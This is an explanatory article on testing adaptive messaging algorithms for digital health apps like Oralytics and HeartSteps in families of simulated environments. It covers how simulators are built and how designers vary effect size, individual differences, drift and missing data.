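# Testing adaptive algorithms in simulated environments that vary effect size, individual differences, drift and missing data

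## Adaptive algorithms and the reasons to test them in simulation

An adaptive algorithm uses the outcomes of its earlier decisions to make later ones. Health apps use adaptive algorithms to choose when to send a message, and online shops use them to choose what to recommend. An adaptive algorithm's behaviour depends on data that do not exist yet, so its designers cannot tell how it will behave just by inspecting it. In digital health, they usually first run it many times on simulated people, under different assumptions about how those people respond. The most important assumptions are about how strongly the treatment works, how much people differ, how their responses change over time, and which data arrive late or never.

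Oralytics is a smartphone app for people at risk of dental disease, paired with an electric toothbrush that contains sensors. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described how they designed its algorithm before the first trial. An hour before a person's usual morning and evening brushing, the algorithm decides whether to send an encouraging message. Each of these moments is a decision point, and the two actions are sending and not sending. A participant stays for ten weeks, which makes 140 decision points.

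Before choosing an action, the algorithm receives the context (often called the "state"): whether it is morning or evening, whether it is a weekday, and how long the person brushed the day before. Afterwards it receives the reward, the measured outcome it is designed to maximize. In the 2022 design, the reward was brushing time in seconds, capped at 180 so that over-brushing would not increase it. The team would have preferred a score for brushing quality, but the toothbrush transmits the data for that score only if the user has plugged in the dock and stands within a few feet of it, which is awkward in a shared bathroom.

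The algorithm updates once a week, refitting its model of the reward to all the data so far. It would in principle learn faster if it updated after every decision, but the phone picks up new instructions only when the user opens the app, and some users leave it closed for days.

The Oralytics algorithm is a contextual bandit, which means it learns which action gives the best immediate reward in each context and ignores later effects. This is a simplification, since a message today may make a person less receptive tomorrow. A fuller form of reinforcement learning (the general name for learning from the results of one's own actions) would also estimate how each message changes the person's future contexts. With 140 noisy observations per person, those estimates would probably be poor, and the team feared that such an algorithm would learn very little before the trial ended. Instead, they designed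 the reward to account for some of the delayed effects. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that ran in the trial, where the reward is brushing quality minus a penalty for sending a message. One part of the penalty applies when someone who already brushes well has recently received more than a set number of messages. The other applies when the number of recent messages passes a second threshold, regardless of how well the person brushes.

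To pick an action the algorithm uses posterior sampling (also Thompson sampling): it takes each action with a probability tied to the current belief that this action is best. The model treats the effect of a message in context $s$ as a weighted sum of context features, $f(s)^\top\beta$. Nobody knows the weights $\beta$, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over them, which usually narrows as data come in. In the classical version the chance of sending a message is

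$$\pi = P\big(f(s)^\top\beta > 0 \mid \text{data so far}\big).$$

Suppose the estimated effect of a message on evenings after poor brushing is 5 extra seconds of brushing, with a standard deviation of 5. About 84% of a normal distribution with those values lies above zero, so the algorithm sends a message with probability 0.84. If the estimated effect on mornings after good brushing is minus 10 seconds, with the same standard deviation, the probability is 0.02.

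The early design of Oralytics kept the probability of sending a message between 0.35 and 0.75, so in the example 0.84 becomes 0.75 and 0.02 becomes 0.35. The reason for these limits is mostly scientific. If the algorithm always sent a message in some context, researchers would have no evenings without a message to compare with, and could not work out what messages do there. But the limits also mean that the algorithm withholds a useful message one time in four and sends a useless one about one time in three. They also leave little to gain from personalization. If a message adds 5 seconds, moving from the lowest allowed probability to the highest gains 0.4 × 5, or 2 seconds per session. MiWaves, an app that aims to help young adults cut down on cannabis, uses limits of 0.2 and 0.8, according to *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024). Both apps, as deployed, also replace the sharp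 cut at zero in the formula with a smooth S-shaped curve, which makes the probabilities more likely to settle at similar values if someone repeats the study.

### Why testing comes first

Every choice in that description (the reward, the context features, the limits, the weekly update) has to be final before the first participant enrols. Trella and colleagues call such decisions a "one-way door" because once a registered trial has begun, the team cannot change the algorithm without jeopardizing the trial's validity. The US National Institutes of Health requires the trials it funds to register in advance, and Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that the registered design includes any algorithm inside the treatment. If the team retuned the algorithm halfway, other scientists could not tell what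 treatment people had received or repeat it. The Oralytics registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), was posted in November 2022, and the main trial started in September 2023. The message probabilities still change every week, but the learning procedure stays fixed, so the designers must choose it without seeing the data it will learn from.

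Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, that each deployment can cost too much for teams to settle every design choice by testing versions against each other live. The Oralytics team, for example, had six candidate algorithms and expected to recruit about 72 participants at four a week. Giving each candidate its own group of 72 would take 432 people and 108 weeks of recruitment for a single comparison. A small pilot does not solve this problem. Oralytics ran one with ten people in spring 2023, which is enough to find out whether the software works but far too few to rank algorithms.

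Adaptive algorithms also have little data from each person. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that the famous successes of reinforcement learning, such as beating champion players of a racing game, relied on almost unlimited practice in an environment that hardly changes. People, by contrast, tire of messages, change over time and can delete the app. An algorithm that performs badly for its first three weeks has used up 42 of a participant's 140 decision points, so how quickly it learns matters about as much as how well it eventually performs. With so little data, theory alone rarely shows which design will learn faster, for instance one that pools everyone's data or one that learns from each person's data separately.

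### Environments, variants and sweeps

A simulated environment is a computer program that stands in for the participants. At each decision point it generates a context, takes in the algorithm's action and returns a reward. It then moves to the next decision point, where earlier actions may have changed the context. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes an environment built for a project that sends people suggestions to be active. The environment is based on records of an earlier trial, ADAPT. It generates the number of steps a person takes in the four hours after a decision point, whether they wear the activity tracker that day, and whether they complete the daily check-in. The researchers run candidate algorithms in it before the next ADAPT trial.

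Designers need more than one simulated environment because they do not know how people will respond, and they sometimes cannot learn this from earlier data. The Oralytics team, for example, had records from ROBAS 2, a study that followed 32 people for 28 days and sent them no messages. A model fitted to those records cannot show how messages affect people, however closely it fits.

The team starts with a base simulator, fitted to earlier data as closely as possible, and makes environment variants by copying it and changing one or more assumptions. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, recommend varying the size and variability of treatment effects, the differences between individuals, the drift in contexts, and the patterns of missing or late data. Each combination should be one that experts could reasonably expect in the real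 deployment. Ghosh and colleagues call the fitted simulator a "digital twin", which can mislead because it imitates a population, not a particular person.

A sweep runs every candidate algorithm many times in every variant. In 2022 the Oralytics team used four variants. Brushing habits either stayed stable or shifted during the study, and messages either affected everyone equally or affected some people more than others. Testing six candidates in four variants, with 100 simulated trials for each pairing, requires 2,400 trials of 72 people, or about 24 million decisions.

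The variants in a sweep represent different assumptions about what nobody can know before the trial. If one candidate does well in all of them, the choice does not depend on which variant is closest to the truth. In the 2022 sweep, one candidate had the highest average reward in all four variants. If the ranking changes from variant to variant, the designers have found an assumption worth checking. A sweep does not give the probability that any variant is true, and it does not cover possibilities that no one thought to include.

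### Other kinds of test

Designers can also estimate a new decision rule's value from logged data, a method called off-policy evaluation. The basic version reweights old records. If the old rule sent a message with probability 0.5 in some context and the new rule would send one with probability 0.75, each logged reward that followed a message there counts 1.5 times, and each reward that followed no message counts half. The rewards come from real people, so the method has the advantage over simulation that no one has to model how people respond. But it works only for actions that the old rule sometimes took, preferably with known probabilities, which is another reason to keep an algorithm's probabilities away from 0 and 1. The ROBAS 2 records cannot be used this way because they contain no messages.

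Logged data are harder to learn from when doctors, rather than a program that randomizes, made the decisions. Doctors treat sicker patients differently, so an analysis can mistake the effect of the patients' condition for the effect of the treatment. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined treatment with clot-preventing drugs in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Learned decision rules seemed to do better than the recorded care, but the apparent gains weakened once the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding. Clinical researchers still rely on such records because it would be hard to justify letting an algorithm experiment on patients outside a formal trial. According to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), there is very little evidence of how the resulting models perform in live use.

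Logged data also cannot show how people would have responded to a different decision. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) faced this limit when examining whether Oralytics sent its prompts at the right hour. The first trial had timed prompts using the brushing times that participants gave at the start. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day windows with both a prompt and a brushing session, the brushing came first. Adapting the prompt time to each person raised the estimated share of prompts within the three hours before brushing from about 43% to 52% or 54%, depending on the method. This estimate assumed that changing the prompt time would not change when people brushed. The researchers therefore also built three simulated variants. One included only the influence of prompts found in the data, and the other two shifted brushing moderately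 or strongly towards the prompt time. With a tolerance of two hours or more, adaptive timing performed better in all three.

A live randomized comparison assigns people by chance to one version or another and estimates the version's effect from the difference in their outcomes, without relying on a model of behaviour. It is the only method described here that can show that an app improves anyone's health. The follow-up to the first Oralytics trial will compare the app with ordinary instruction alone and has a target of 230 adults, according to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*. The trial will test the app as a whole, but it won't show how a rejected algorithm would have performed.

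A live trial of ordinary size also cannot separate close candidates. In the 2022 sweep, the average brushing time under a given algorithm varied between simulated trials with a standard deviation of about six seconds (ten times the published standard error for 100 trials), while the two best candidates differed by roughly half a second. One live trial with 72 people per algorithm could not detect that difference. Running 100 simulated trials reduced the uncertainty in each average to about 0.6 seconds, which is still no smaller than the gap, but a designer can run another thousand for a more precise answer. Simulation also allows a check that field data cannot, because designers can compare what the algorithm learned with the true effect of a message that they wrote into the program.

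Adaptive stress testing differs from testing adaptive algorithms because "adaptive" describes the search for failures, not the system under test. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of events that makes a safety-critical system fail. It applies the method to a prototype of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search steered the simulated pilots' manoeuvres and counted a failure when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. It found failures in 18 of 100 encounters. This rate does not estimate how often the system fails in service, because the encounters began from positions likely to end in a near miss and the search then pushed them towards one.

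The search shows how each failure happened. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first alert, so the aircraft that had orders to climb began its climb from below the other. A team that lists its variants by hand might never have included that case. However, when a search finds no failure, Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed it. The method also does not measure average performance, which is what matters for a brushing app, because a badly designed messaging algorithm usually makes thousands of slightly poor decisions rather than causing one disaster.

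Engineers who test self-driving cars use related search methods, and those consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) named the number of dimensions in a driving scenario as a key limitation. Sweeps have the same problem even with few dimensions, since four uncertain assumptions at three levels each make 81 environments.

The best-documented simulation sweeps come from digital health groups, especially the researchers behind HeartSteps (an app that encourages walking), Oralytics and MiWaves. Statisticians also simulate adaptive clinical trials when planning them, but in these trials the algorithm is part of the experiment, not the treatment. It may drop a failing drug or change the number of patients. Technology firms run bandits in recommendation, advertising and online marketplaces, and researchers have built simulators such as RecSim and MARS-Gym for recommender systems.

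## Building a family of simulated environments

Trella and colleagues built the Oralytics simulator within the PCS (predictability, computability, stability) framework, which the statistician Bin Yu devised for checking data analyses. An analyst who follows it checks whether a model predicts unseen data, whether the computation is practical, and whether the results survive small changes to the data or the method.

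An adaptive algorithm chooses actions instead of predicting, so Trella and colleagues replaced predictability with personalization, meaning how well the algorithm raises each person's reward. Besides the average reward, they measure the 25th percentile of people's averages to see how people who brush little fare. They also measure the average after 20, 40, 60 and more decision points to see how fast the algorithm learns. They extend computability to cover anything that could stop the algorithm from working in the field, including late data and a small engineering budget. Stability means that the algorithm runs for weeks without anyone stepping in and performs well in every environment variant. Each variant should represent a concern that someone on the team has about the coming trial.

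In their paper on digital twins, Gazi and colleagues divide the construction into five steps:

1. Draw a graph of what causes what in the coming deployment.
2. Collect earlier data on as many of the graph's variables as possible.
3. Find where the earlier data differ from the coming deployment, and fill the gaps with assumptions that experts accept.
4. Build the base simulator, compare its output with real data, and rebuild it until the match is good enough.
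5. Create variants to cover assumptions that may be wrong.

After the deployment, the team updates the simulator with the new data and uses it to plan the next version.

The graph mainly helps a team see what it is leaving out. The current HeartSteps graph links walking suggestions to step counts, app use and the person's attitude towards exercise. A missing arrow means the team believes the effect is weak or absent. Gazi and colleagues recommend ranking the possible arrows by importance, ignoring those below a cut-off, and later building variants that restore the effects just below it. The graph also needs variables that the algorithm will never observe, because the simulator has to include whatever drives people's behaviour.

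In the second step, Gazi and colleagues advise keeping the patchy records left by people who lose interest in an app, though many analysts would discard them. They reason that the next trial will also include such people, who may have the most to gain from a better algorithm.

### The Oralytics base simulator

The ROBAS 2 records contain 1,792 brushing windows, two a day for each of 32 people. In 675 of these windows (38%), the person did not brush. When people did brush, they took a little over two minutes on average. The brushing times have a large spike at zero and a broad hump above it, which a bell curve cannot reproduce.

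The team first tried one zero-inflated Poisson model for all 32 people. This kind of model randomly decides whether the person intends to brush, and if so draws the number of seconds from a Poisson distribution, which statisticians normally use for counts. The context shifts both the probability that the person intends to brush and the average duration. With the same weights for everyone, the simulated people differed too little from one another, and each person's brushing varied too little from session to session.

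Next the team fitted the same model class to each person separately. This worked for some people but failed for those whose brushing times varied more. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its average, so someone who brushes for 120 seconds on average gets a standard deviation of only 11 seconds, apart from any variation that the context explains. The real sessions had a standard deviation of 48 seconds, although part of that reflects differences between people.

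The team therefore added two hurdle models, which set the spread separately from the average. A hurdle model first settles whether the person brushes, then draws a duration for the sessions that happen. In the square-root version,

$$Z \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(1-\text{sigmoid}(g(S)^\top w_b)\big),\qquad Y \sim \mathcal{N}\big(g(S)^\top w_\mu,\ \sigma^2\big),\qquad D = Z\,Y^2.$$

Here $D$ is the brushing time in seconds and $Z$ is 1 if the person brushes and 0 if not. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The context vector $g(S)$ contains a constant, whether it is morning or evening, the previous day's total brushing, whether it is a weekday or weekend, and the share of windows in the past week with any brushing. Each person has their own weights $w_b$ and $w_\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The other hurdle model uses the exponential of $Y$ instead of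 its square.

Suppose in some context a person brushes with probability 0.6, and $Y$ has mean 11 and standard deviation 2. Sessions then average $11^2 + 2^2 = 125$ seconds, with a standard deviation of about 44. A Poisson model with the same average would have a standard deviation of about 11. Counting missed windows as zero, this person averages 75 seconds per window.

The team fitted all three model classes to each person's 56 windows and kept the one with the smallest root mean squared error. This was the zero-inflated Poisson model for 14 people and each of the two hurdle models for nine. In a version of the simulator that also includes the day of the study, so that habits can drift, the zero-inflated Poisson model was chosen for 17 people and the hurdle models for seven and eight. A hurdle model has 11 parameters per person, and a typical person had only about 35 sessions to learn durations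 from, so the team also used a prior that pulls the weights towards zero.

The selection rule measures only how far each observed duration lies from the model's average, so it doesn't reward a realistic spread, even though the team had added the hurdle models because the Poisson spread was too narrow. Some people may therefore have ended up with a Poisson model that predicts their average well but produces durations that vary far too little.

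To check the result, Trella and colleagues simulated the ROBAS 2 study 100 times and compared the output with the real records:

| | Real data | Simulator without drift | Simulator with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows without brushing | 37.7% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| Average duration when people brushed (seconds) | 137.8 | 131.3 | 134.7 |
| Variance of those durations | 2,327 | 2,393 | 2,253 |
| Variance between people's averages | 1,416 | 1,699 | 1,400 |
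| Average variance within a person | 1,161 | 1,406 | 1,473 |

The simulated averages are close to the real ones. The variances between and within people are up to 27% too high, except that the version with drift almost exactly matches the variance between people. Trella and colleagues also compared each model's squared errors with the variance it predicts, using a statistic that should be near 1. Its average was 0.81 for whether people brushed and 3.6 for how long they brushed, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.3 for the latter. They call these results close to 1, which seems fair for 0.81 but generous for 3.6. For at least some people, the simulated sessions are much more regular than the real ones. All of these checks also use the same data as the fitting. Gazi and colleagues recommend also testing against held-out data.

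The team deliberately used different models for the simulator and the candidate algorithms. For example, the simulated effect of a message depends on whether it is a weekend, but the algorithms ignore this. The sweep therefore also tests how well the algorithms perform when their model of people is wrong.

A hurdle model would also be a bad choice inside the algorithm. Suppose the only effect of messages is to get people to brush on tired evenings when they would otherwise have skipped it, and that these sessions are short. Sessions after a message would then be shorter on average, and an algorithm that compared only the sessions that took place would wrongly estimate that messages shorten brushing. The simulator avoids this problem because its designers set the effect of a message by assumption.

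To simulate a trial, the program draws 72 people with replacement from the 32 fitted ones, so each real person appears a little more than twice on average. Four simulated people join each week, as in the recruitment plan.

### Generating contexts or replaying recorded ones

Every simulator needs an outcome model, which gives the probability of each outcome for a given context and action, $P(Y_t = y \mid S_t = s, A_t = a)$. It also needs a way to produce the next context. A transition model does this by giving the probability of each possible next context, $P(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s, A_t = a)$. Producing the next context is simple in Oralytics because the time of day and the weekend follow the calendar, and the other features summarize brushing that the outcome model has already simulated. Contexts such as location, weather and recent walking are harder to generate, and errors in one simulated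 context carry over into the next.

The HeartSteps team avoided this by replaying real contexts. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes how they tuned the algorithm for the second version of the app, HeartSteps V2, with records from the first. V1 had 37 participants for 42 days, with five decision points a day and a 30% chance of a walking suggestion at each. For each participant, they kept the recorded sequence of contexts, including times when the app could not send anything because, for example, the person might be driving. They also kept the residuals, the part of each outcome that a regression could not explain. V2 was to last 90 days, so they filled the remaining 48 by picking days at random from the same person's 42.

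At each of the resulting 450 decision points, the simulator takes the recorded context, lets the algorithm choose, and computes the reward as

$$R_t = g(S_t)^\top \alpha + A_t\, f(S_t)^\top \beta + \epsilon_t .$$

The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The first term is the expected reward without a suggestion, the second adds the effect of a suggestion if the algorithm sends one, and $\epsilon_t$ is the recorded residual. The algorithm affects only one part of the context, a running tally of recent suggestions that shrinks by 5% at every decision point and rises by 1 after a suggestion.

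Replay keeps real sequences intact within each day, including odd combinations that a modeller would be unlikely to invent. However, the rest of the context does not respond to the algorithm's actions. If a suggestion at noon leads a simulated person to walk an extra thousand steps, the afternoon record still contains the real person's step count. Gazi and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that digital treatments usually have little immediate effect on a person's situation compared with ordinary noise. That is plausible for weather and location, but less so for the previous day's step count, which is also one of the HeartSteps features. Shuffling days to fill the last 48 also removes any trend in the contexts over that period.

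Replay and resampling carry another risk, which *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) lists among the pitfalls of simulation. Resampled data behave as if they came from an infinite population exactly like the sample, so a small effect that was not statistically significant in the trial is real in that population. The HeartSteps simulator has the same problem because it sets $\beta$ to the regression estimate, whether or not that estimate differed clearly from zero.

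The newest HeartSteps simulator provides some evidence on when resampling is good enough. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, trained a generative model on step counts from 1,507 wearers of activity trackers and then adapted it to HeartSteps. The model generates a week of hourly steps and can respond to an algorithm's choices during that week. They compared it with simpler simulators by measuring how far simulated days were from real ones, so lower scores are better. When the old and new populations were alike, a method that resamples recorded hours scored 9.65 and the generative model scored 10.22. When the populations differed, the resampler scored 10.81 and the generative model scored 8.34, which is about as close as real data from the new trial are to each other.

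Xu and colleagues also measured how much daily rhythms varied between simulated people, as a fraction of the variation between real people. In the trial with the new population, the simpler simulators reached at most 0.12 on either of two measures. The generative model reached about 0.3, so its simulated people were still much too alike. A simulator with too little variation between people will tend to favour algorithms that pool everyone's data. Xu and colleagues tested how realistic the simulated people were, but have not yet used the simulator to choose an algorithm for a live trial.

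### When old data do not match the coming trial

Gazi and colleagues use the term data-deployment mismatch for any difference between the data used to build a simulator and the deployment it is meant to imitate. HeartSteps had several such mismatches between its first two versions. V1 recruited healthy, sedentary adults in Michigan, and V2 recruited people with mildly raised blood pressure in Seattle. The Jawbone wristband from V1 was no longer available, so V2 used a Fitbit, and two devices can count the same walk differently. The V2 algorithm also used a measure of how much people engaged with the app, which V1 did not record.

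If the earlier data lack a variable, designers can generate it from related ones. For example, the team behind the next HeartSteps algorithm wants to improve people's attitude towards physical activity, which earlier trials did not ask about. They fit a model that infers this attitude from how often people were active with and without a prompt. If the population or the season has changed, designers can adjust the parameters in the direction experts expect, or increase the simulated variance so that the environments cover people unlike the earlier participants. If the data don't determine a value, designers vary it across the environments.

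The Oralytics trial also lasts longer than ROBAS 2, at 70 days rather than 28. In the version with drift, the team rescaled the day of the study to run from –1 to 1 in both cases, so the change that the models estimated over four weeks is spread over ten. The ROBAS 2 data could not show whether habits would keep changing at the original pace or settle.

Two groups can have similar average activity but very different activity patterns. Xu and colleagues compared trials of heart patients in Seattle with a later trial that enrolled overweight adults in Southern California after the pandemic began. Participants averaged 329 steps per hour in Seattle and 350 in California. But the Seattle participants took no steps in 42% of recorded hours, compared with 11.5% in California, and their activity peaked around midday, while the Californians' peaked in the morning and late afternoon. An algorithm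 tuned on the Seattle data would receive quite different contexts at the same hours in California.

Xu and colleagues tried to predict that change using only information the team could have had before the new trial. They gave a language model the trial's location and entry criteria, had it forecast how activity would spread over the day, and shifted the simulator towards the forecast. This worked almost as well as shifting it towards the real pattern, with an average error of 53 steps per hour compared with 48, but the forecast missed the early-morning peak. The test may also have been easier than a real forecast, because a recent language model is trained on text about life after the pandemic that a scientist planning the trial in early 2020 could not have read.

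### Conditions that every variant must meet

Every variant has to describe people who could exist, so Gazi and colleagues ask designers to write down matching conditions, which are statistics that every variant must reproduce or ranges in which its output must fall. A team might require that people differ by at least a certain amount, or that the effect of a message stay within the range that behavioural scientists consider possible. Other conditions, such as the dropout rate, come from earlier deployments.

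Changing one parameter often changes a statistic that the designer meant to keep fixed. Suppose every simulated person brushes in 62% of windows, and the designer then gives people's log-odds of brushing a standard deviation of 2 around the same mean. Because the sigmoid flattens near 0 and 1, the average share falls to about 58%. If the real share is 62%, the designer has to raise the constant term to restore it. Otherwise the variant has both more varied people and less brushing overall, and nobody can tell which change affected the algorithms.

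The drifting version of the Oralytics simulator passes this kind of test, because both versions come within three percentage points of the real share of missed windows. A variant that changes only the response to messages should pass automatically when there are no messages.

Conditions can also be too strict. Requiring every variant to resemble the earlier data in all respects rules out the surprises the variants were meant to cover. A condition makes sense where data or established science determine a value. For example, a team has little basis for restricting how quickly simulated people tire of messages that real people have never received.

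### Choosing which variants to run

Morris, White and Crowther regard a simulation study as an experiment and recommend planning it under five headings, ADEMP (aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures). In a sweep, the aim is to choose an algorithm, and the data-generating mechanisms are the environments. The estimand is the quantity to estimate, such as the difference in average reward between two candidates. The methods are the candidates themselves, and the performance measures include average and 25th-percentile reward. Morris and colleagues note that planners usually spend most of their time on the data-generating mechanisms. In a sample of 100 articles with simulation studies from one medical statistics journal, 97 studies generated data from a parametric model, and 69 of those took none of their parameter values from real data.

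Suppose a team wants to vary effect size, heterogeneity, drift and missing data, each at a low, middle and high level. The plan that takes the least computation is to start with every parameter at its middle level and change one at a time. This requires nine environments, the base plus two alternatives for each of the four parameters. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), this is still the simplest and most common form of sensitivity analysis. It is also easy to interpret, because any change in the result must come from the one altered parameter, at least near the base. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) adds that small departures from a working baseline are less likely to make the program fail.

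The plan cannot detect interactions, where the effect of one parameter depends on another, because it never changes two at once. Trella and colleagues expect an interaction of this kind in the choice between pooling everyone's data and learning from each person separately. Separate learning should win if people differ a lot and each person also supplies enough data. Either condition alone may not be sufficient. The following invented figures show the lead of a pooled algorithm over separate learning, in seconds of brushing per session:

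| | Much data missing | Some missing | Little missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People differ little | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| People differ somewhat | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| People differ a lot | 2.0 | 1.0 | –1.0 |

The pooled algorithm loses by one second in the bottom right corner, but changing one parameter at a time would miss this. That approach covers only the middle row and the middle column, where the pooled algorithm always wins. From those results, a designer would guess that it also wins in the corner, by 1.5 – 0.5 – 0.5 = 0.5 seconds.

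Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, give a geometric version of the argument. If the possible parameter values form a cube with the base at its centre, changing one parameter at a time only reaches points inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, and never gets near the corners. The sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions, 31% in four and only 0.25% in ten. The true coverage is worse, since the design visits only a few points along the axes. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third still relied on this method for sensitivity analysis, although most of the models were clearly nonlinear.

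Morris and colleagues suggest a small extra check. The team uses the one-at-a-time runs to predict the result in an untested combination, then simulates that combination and compares the two results. In the example above, a tenth environment would be enough if the team picked the right combination. Testing every combination of two changes would add 24 environments to the original nine, for 33 in all.

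A full factorial grid runs every combination, here 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 environments, and reveals every interaction at those levels. The four variants of the 2022 Oralytics sweep formed a small full grid of drift and individual differences in response, and showed almost no interaction between them. With the same linear reward model, full pooling led separate learning by 5.3 seconds in the simplest environment. Adding drift alone raised the lead to 5.6 seconds, and adding individual differences alone lowered it to 4.1. If these effects simply added, the lead with both would be 4.4 seconds, and the simulation gave 4.3. However, Trella and colleagues warn that their four environments may have been too similar to separate the algorithms, so the lack of interaction there is little evidence about wider ranges.

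With six candidates and 100 simulated trials for each pairing, nine environments require 5,400 trials and 81 require 48,600. That is feasible for a simple algorithm, and Gazi and colleagues expect staff time to cost more than computing. But the full grid grows to 729 environments with six parameters and 6,561 with eight. A fractional factorial design runs a balanced selection from the grid. For four parameters at three levels, a selection of nine can include every combination of levels for any two parameters exactly once, so one of the nine environments would fall in the troublesome corner. With only those nine, however, an interaction between two parameters cannot be distinguished from the separate effect of another parameter. A selection of 27 allows the separate effects to be distinguished from interactions between two parameters, although some of those interactions still cannot be distinguished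 from one another.

Random sampling draws each parameter from its whole range instead of from a few fixed levels. The designer can then choose any number of environments, and a common rule of thumb is ten per parameter, or 40 here. If the pooled algorithm loses only when two particular parameters are both in their top third, it loses in one ninth of the space. Forty random draws miss that region less than 1% of the time, and nine draws miss it 35% of the time. If three parameters must all be in their top third, 40 draws miss the region 22% of the time. Latin hypercube sampling spreads the draws more evenly by dividing each parameter's range into 40 equal slices, one per environment, and using every slice once. This covers each parameter's range well, but how the parameters' values are combined is still left to chance.

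Random designs also allow a global sensitivity analysis, which apportions the variation in the results among the parameters while all of them vary. The simplest measure for parameter $x_i$ is

$$\eta_i^2 = \frac{V\big(E(y \mid x_i)\big)}{V(y)},$$

the share of the variance of the result $y$ that would disappear, on average, if someone fixed $x_i$. As *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) explains for a model of a physical system, the aim is to rank parameters across the whole space and not around a single point. In the invented table, heterogeneity and missing data each account for 44% of the variance in the pooled algorithm's lead, which leaves 11% for their interaction. Yet the interaction is what reverses the ranking. A designer who has to choose between algorithms therefore needs to look at where the lead changes sign as well as at the shares.

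Adversarial search looks for the environments in which a candidate does worst. It works like the adaptive stress testing of aircraft software in the previous section, but searches over the simulator's parameters instead of events within an encounter. It has no fixed number of runs. A simple version starts at the base, tries all eight single changes, moves to the worst result and repeats. The first round runs the nine environments of the one-at-a-time design, and the second runs six more. In the invented table, the search reaches the bad corner in the second round, because each single step towards it already shrinks the lead.

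A search can still miss a failure if no single step toward it makes the algorithm perform worse. It also needs strict limits on what counts as a plausible environment, since it will push every parameter to the edge of its range if that worsens the algorithm's performance. The search tends to exaggerate how badly the algorithm performs, because the worst result in noisy simulations is often partly due to chance. Designers should rerun the worst environment with new random numbers before they reject an algorithm because of it.

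## Varying the size of the treatment effect

Designers who vary the strength of a treatment first have to decide how to measure it, and the Oralytics, MiWaves and HeartSteps teams did this in ways that give quite different numbers. The raw effect of a message in context $s$ is the difference it makes to the average reward:

$$\Delta(s) = E(R \mid s, \text{message}) - E(R \mid s, \text{no message}).$$

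The raw effect is measured in the units of the reward, such as seconds of brushing, so it cannot be compared across apps. The standardized effect size, $d$, divides the average raw effect by the standard deviation of the reward. In the ROBAS 2 records, brushing time averages 86 seconds per window, counting missed windows as zero, with a standard deviation of about 77 seconds. A message that adds 5 seconds therefore has a $d$ of 0.065. By Jacob Cohen's convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

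The signal-to-noise ratio divides the effect only by the noise, the variation that a model cannot explain from the context. If the context explained half the variance in brushing time, the remaining standard deviation would be 54 seconds and the ratio for the same message would be 0.09. Trella and colleagues expect low ratios in digital health. A single prompt usually has a small short-term effect, and the app does not record mood, stress or company, so their influence on behaviour counts as noise.

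### Environments in which messages do nothing

Every sweep should include an environment with zero effect, since the treatment may not work. All candidates should earn the same average reward in that environment, so a consistent difference between them points to a bug. The environment also shows how many useless messages people receive, and how often an algorithm or a later analysis falsely detects a benefit.

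The algorithm's probabilities also behave differently when the treatment has no effect. Under classical posterior sampling, which has a sharp cut at zero, the probability of sending a message never settles, however much data the algorithm collects. Before any limits apply, it is about as likely to end a trial near 0.1 as near 0.9. The S-shaped curve in MiWaves gives a probability of 0.3 when the estimated effect is zero, so repeated trials should end up near that value.

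None of the four sweeps in this section includes an environment where the effect is exactly zero throughout. In four of the nine MiWaves variants, the effect fades to zero by the last day. The MiWaves team describes one set of runs as having no signal, but these runs used the fitted simulator, where $d$ is about 0.12.

### Choosing an effect without treatment data

ROBAS 2 sent no messages, so the Oralytics team had to choose the effect of a message without any data on it. Trella and colleagues used two rules:

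1. The effect of a message should be no larger than the typical effect of baseline features such as the time of day, or at most of the same order.
2. The effect of a message should vary between people about as much as the effects of those features do.

To apply the first rule, they took the absolute values of each person's fitted weights for the four context features in the base simulator, then averaged them over the features and over everyone with the same type of model. They did this separately for whether people brush and for how long, because the messages were meant to improve both.

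For the variants in which people respond differently, the program draws each person's effect from a normal distribution around that average. Following the second rule, the standard deviation is the spread in people's own average weights. For whether people brush, the standard deviation is about 0.19 on the log-odds scale. An increase of that size would move someone who brushes in 62% of windows to about 66%.

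The first rule did not produce small effects, although it sounds cautious. In the simulator without drift, people who get no messages brush for about 78 seconds per window on average. When messages affected everyone equally, the best candidate raised this to 109 seconds, even though it never sent a message with a probability above 0.75. Each message must therefore have added roughly 40 seconds, or about half a standard deviation, including any effect on later brushing.

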